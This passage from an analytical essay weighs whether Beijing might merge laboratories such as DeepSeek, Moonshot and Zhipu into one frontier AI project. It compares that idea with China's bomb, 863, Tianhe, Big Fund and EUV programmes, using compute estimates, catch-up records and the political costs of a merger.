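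Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, describes the present arrangement as "managed pluralism", in which the state plans electricity, data centres, chips and the training of engineers together, and companies then compete. In an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. This is also a form of mobilization, and Yu's account implies that Beijing could put far more electricity and computing behind frontier AI without merging any laboratories.

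Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, is less sure that anyone manages the pluralism. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its main model by 99 percent, and its rivals followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut permanent. Companies offer millions to lure away each other's researchers, and Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (2026) also reports that three more big companies, which it likens to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have started building their own language models.

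Lin concludes that Beijing is struggling to impose order on all this, but most of the evidence comes from areas where Beijing has given no firm instructions. It shows that companies and provinces compete when the central government lets them, which is less surprising than if they had defied an instruction to stop.

### The programmes compared

The outcomes of the earlier programmes depended heavily on five conditions, and a frontier AI effort differs from the bomb on most of them:

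| Programme | Was the target known? | Was there one customer? | Who owned the assets? | Did foreign parts matter? | What counted as success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Yes | Yes, the state | The state | Yes, until 1960 | A test or a launch |
| 863 Program | Mostly, foreign technology | No | Universities, institutes, companies | In some projects | Patents and expert review |
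| Tianhe | Yes, first place in a ranking | One buyer, many users | A military university and public centres | Yes, American chips | Speed on Linpack |
| Big Fund | Yes, chips already on sale | No, a world market | Companies with state and private owners | Yes, factory machines | Output, sales and profit |
| EUV prototype | Yes, ASML's machine | A few chipmakers | State institutes and Huawei | Yes, second-hand parts | Working chips |
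| One frontier AI effort | Partly, because it moves | No, except in security | Mostly private companies | Yes, chips and memory | Test scores, then use |

Engineers can learn what a leading model does by trying it, but they don't know exactly how its developer made it, and the developer will have released a better one before they can copy it. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy, writes in Qiushi that the time between one top model and the next has shrunk from months to weeks since 2024. In 1959 Zhou Enlai could tell the nuclear ministry to plan on eight years, because a bomb would still be worth having by then.

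China's army would accept a missile that the Soviet Union had already retired, but programmers and factories can switch to a better or cheaper AI model within a day. A model for finding flaws in software is the exception. If Beijing wanted such a model, the security services would be the only customer that mattered, and their tests would be almost as clear as a bomb test because the model would either break into a system or fail. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding these flaws, while the US National Security Agency reportedly used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

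Frontier AI in China is mostly private. Private companies own the leading models and the methods behind them, and the state's shares in DeepSeek give it almost no votes, though it does control the telecom companies' data centres. AI researchers can also resign, which few people at the weapons base could do.

China depends less on foreign parts than it did. According to Chan, Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent before 2023. But market share does not show which chips companies use for their largest training runs, and Huawei's chips have depended on foreign memory.

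Test scores are the quickest way to judge a model, but a laboratory that has to satisfy an official can prepare for the test, just as supercomputer builders can tune a machine for the Linpack benchmark. Whether people choose a model over its rivals is a better measure, but finding out takes months, and officials may not want to wait.

The AI effort resembles the Big Fund's chip companies more than the bomb programme. A secret model for cyber operations would be closer to the bomb programme because it would have one customer and a clear test, but the private laboratories and the shortage of chips would remain.

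### A bomb or a chip industry

One part of the work, the large training run, does resemble building a bomb. The team settles the model's size, its training text and the arrangement of the chips beforehand. The run then takes weeks or months, and a delay in power or equipment holds up everyone. The methods of Zhou's committee would help here, because someone with authority could assign each task to a named person and make sure that the electricity and chips arrived on time.

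But the training run is a small part of a laboratory's work. Researchers first do hundreds of small experiments to learn which ideas are worth trying at full size. Afterwards they train the model to be useful, see where it fails in real use, and start on the next one. Chip factories improve in a similar way, as engineers correct one small fault after another, and both kinds of work depend on people who remember what went wrong last time. Language models also lose their value sooner than bombs. A model from 2024 has little value now that better ones are free, while a bomb tested in 1964 could still deter an enemy in 1974.

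A merged project would therefore have to keep up with a leader that never stops. Suppose that it aims to match the best American model on the day it starts:

gap at the finish = months from the order to the finished model

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about two to three months, and Chan puts it at several months or more. If a merged project took a year to negotiate its terms, move its equipment and train the model, it would finish a year behind, which is worse than the separate companies are doing now. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because a real team would revise its plans along the way and more computing would help, but the time spent on merging would still matter a great deal.

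People who disagree about the value of a merger often disagree about whether AI has a finish line. Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, expects AGI to be an evolving ecosystem that competitors can copy, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If he is right, there is little reason to disrupt the industry to reach AGI a few months sooner.

The Cairo Review gives more weight to a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic said that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If they reached that point, a short lead could grow quickly, and Beijing would have a strong reason to treat the next model as it once treated the bomb. But the Review does not expect an unmistakable moment like the first nuclear test, so China's leaders might not realize they needed to mobilize until it was too late.

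### Following a visible leader

Chinese developers have had the same latecomer's advantages as the bomb designers. They can also train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Chan cites American companies that have documented large distillation campaigns, but thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. Yu Xiaohui claims that leading Chinese teams can catch up on key technologies within one or two model cycles. An official writing in a Party journal is likely to be optimistic, but the narrow gap between Chinese and American models supports the view that Chinese teams can catch up quickly.

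China's wider record of catching up is good too. Cheung describes a 2018 series in a newspaper close to the science ministry that listed 35 technologies for which China depended on other countries. When Chinese media reviewed the list in 2023, they found that China still depended on others for only 14. The reviewers were not independent, and the remaining technologies were probably the hardest. Even so, the result fits the record of the 863 Program, which was better at following foreign technology than at leaping ahead of it.

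All this makes a merger look less necessary. The Chinese companies caught up while competing with one another, and each could copy whatever worked for the others. A single project would mainly help with computing power, because the Chinese companies cannot copy the amount that American companies can afford.

Chinese developers may also find it harder to study the leading American models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, and American companies now share information to stop distillation. Chinese developers would then be like the country's bomb designers after 1960, who had a general idea of what foreigners had built but got no further help. They would have to find more of the methods themselves, which several independent teams usually do better than one. But a hidden American breakthrough is also the event most likely to frighten Beijing into merging those teams.

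### If Beijing merged three laboratories

Suppose that Beijing ordered DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu to train one model together on computers from China Mobile and China Telecom. It would probably take a shock to bring this about. The Cairo Review lists five conditions that might push Beijing towards harder measures:

- A laboratory becomes indispensable and resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious security or political incident.
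- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other interests.
- Beijing loses control over computing, for instance because companies train their models abroad.

Fear of American attack preceded the bomb programme, and the Belgrade bombing preceded the 995 Program, so the record supports the idea that danger precedes mobilization. The last condition already holds in part, because Chinese companies have rented many chips in South-East Asia. Even then, the Review expects Beijing to start with licences, compulsory access to models and control over who gets computing power.

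In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chance of something similar. In their hypothetical scenario, China develops a model as capable as Mythos, the state keeps the full version for itself, and Zhipu becomes the national champion while its rivals sign over computing power. Three of the writers put the probability at 10, 15 and 20 percent, and Irene Zhang put it at 45. These are guesses by well-informed people about one scenario. They disagree mostly because they give different weight to the Party's fear of losing control.

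The Politburo Standing Committee would have to approve the order, and Ding Xuexiang's Central Science and Technology Commission would probably carry it out. Ding has said that China would not join "unrestrained international competition" in AI, so he would have to change course. The state-owned telecom companies would obey. The private laboratories have no minister above them, but regulators could hold up their models or investigate their owners, who all remember what happened to Ant and Didi, so open refusal is unlikely. Disputes over money and chips would better show whether Ding's commission has the authority that Zhou's committee had.

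Each party would lose something. DeepSeek would have to share unpublished methods, and Liang Wenfeng would lose the control that investors had just agreed to let him keep. In return, DeepSeek might get enough computing power to train the largest models, which Liang has said it cannot afford to do. Moonshot and Zhipu would put their best people on a model they did not own while ByteDance and Alibaba competed for their customers. The telecom companies would give up rental income and turn away some of the hospitals and factories that the AI Plus plan is meant to help.

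City governments would object as well. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, and Moonshot and Zhipu are in Beijing. American Affairs reports that Hangzhou has committed 10 billion yuan over four years to computing vouchers. The city's officials need local successes to justify the money. An order to the cities would probably have to be as specific as the closest precedent, the Central Committee's itemized order of July 1961.

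Computing would be the easiest thing to pool, but it might not be enough. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's whole October funding round would buy the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s. If all three laboratories could spend that much:

3 × 110,000 = 330,000 H100-equivalents

330,000 ÷ 1.7 million = about 19 percent of OpenAI's computing power

Adding Huawei's likely 2026 output would bring the total to about 1.2 million, or 71 percent. The leaders would have to take those chips from every other Chinese customer and install them close enough together to work on one model. China's total AI computing is somewhat larger than OpenAI's, so scarcity alone does not rule the project out. It would depend on how many other uses the leadership would sacrifice. In 1961 the leadership kept the bomb programme going through a famine, but an AI project would compete with the factories and services that Beijing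 now wants to modernize.

Someone would then have to choose a design, and each laboratory has its own software, data and strong opinions about what works. The nuclear ministry faced a similar choice when it backed uranium and stopped building the plutonium plant. Small experiments would give some evidence, but the people best able to interpret them would work for the three competitors. Lily, another of the four ChinaTalk writers, makes a similar point about briefing the government on AI: everyone who knows enough to do it also has a stake in the race. The panel that approved the Hanxin chip had the same weakness. If officials avoided the choice by giving each company a share of the model, they would repeat the mistake of the 863 Program.

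The hardest part for China's leaders would be keeping the researchers. Yu notes that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China. Far fewer have trained a frontier model, and many of those have lived abroad and could leave again. The government could limit travel and pay large bonuses, as it already does. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized laboratory could lose its best people and slow down as it answered to officials, even with plenty of state computing power. It also finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories have worked closely with the military, so secrecy rules would be new to most of their staff. Managers can keep the EUV engineers in separate teams because they are copying a machine that changes slowly, but AI researchers need to know quickly what their colleagues have tried.

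The project could still produce a good model. It would have three experienced teams with several times their usual computing power, and its chances would be better if they considered the work vital to the country. They might do best on the first model, while the sense of emergency lasted and the methods they brought with them were fresh. The second and third would be harder, because by then the project would have lost some of its people and would no longer have three competitors trying different ideas.

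Beijing could get most of the computing power without the merger by choosing one laboratory and sending the chips there. This is closer to ChinaTalk's scenario and to Huawei's role in chipmaking tools, and it would spare the chosen team a year of arguments about whose software to use. The other companies could keep working with what they had left, and their work would provide a comparison for judging the chosen laboratory. But officials might back the wrong laboratory, as they probably would have in 2023.
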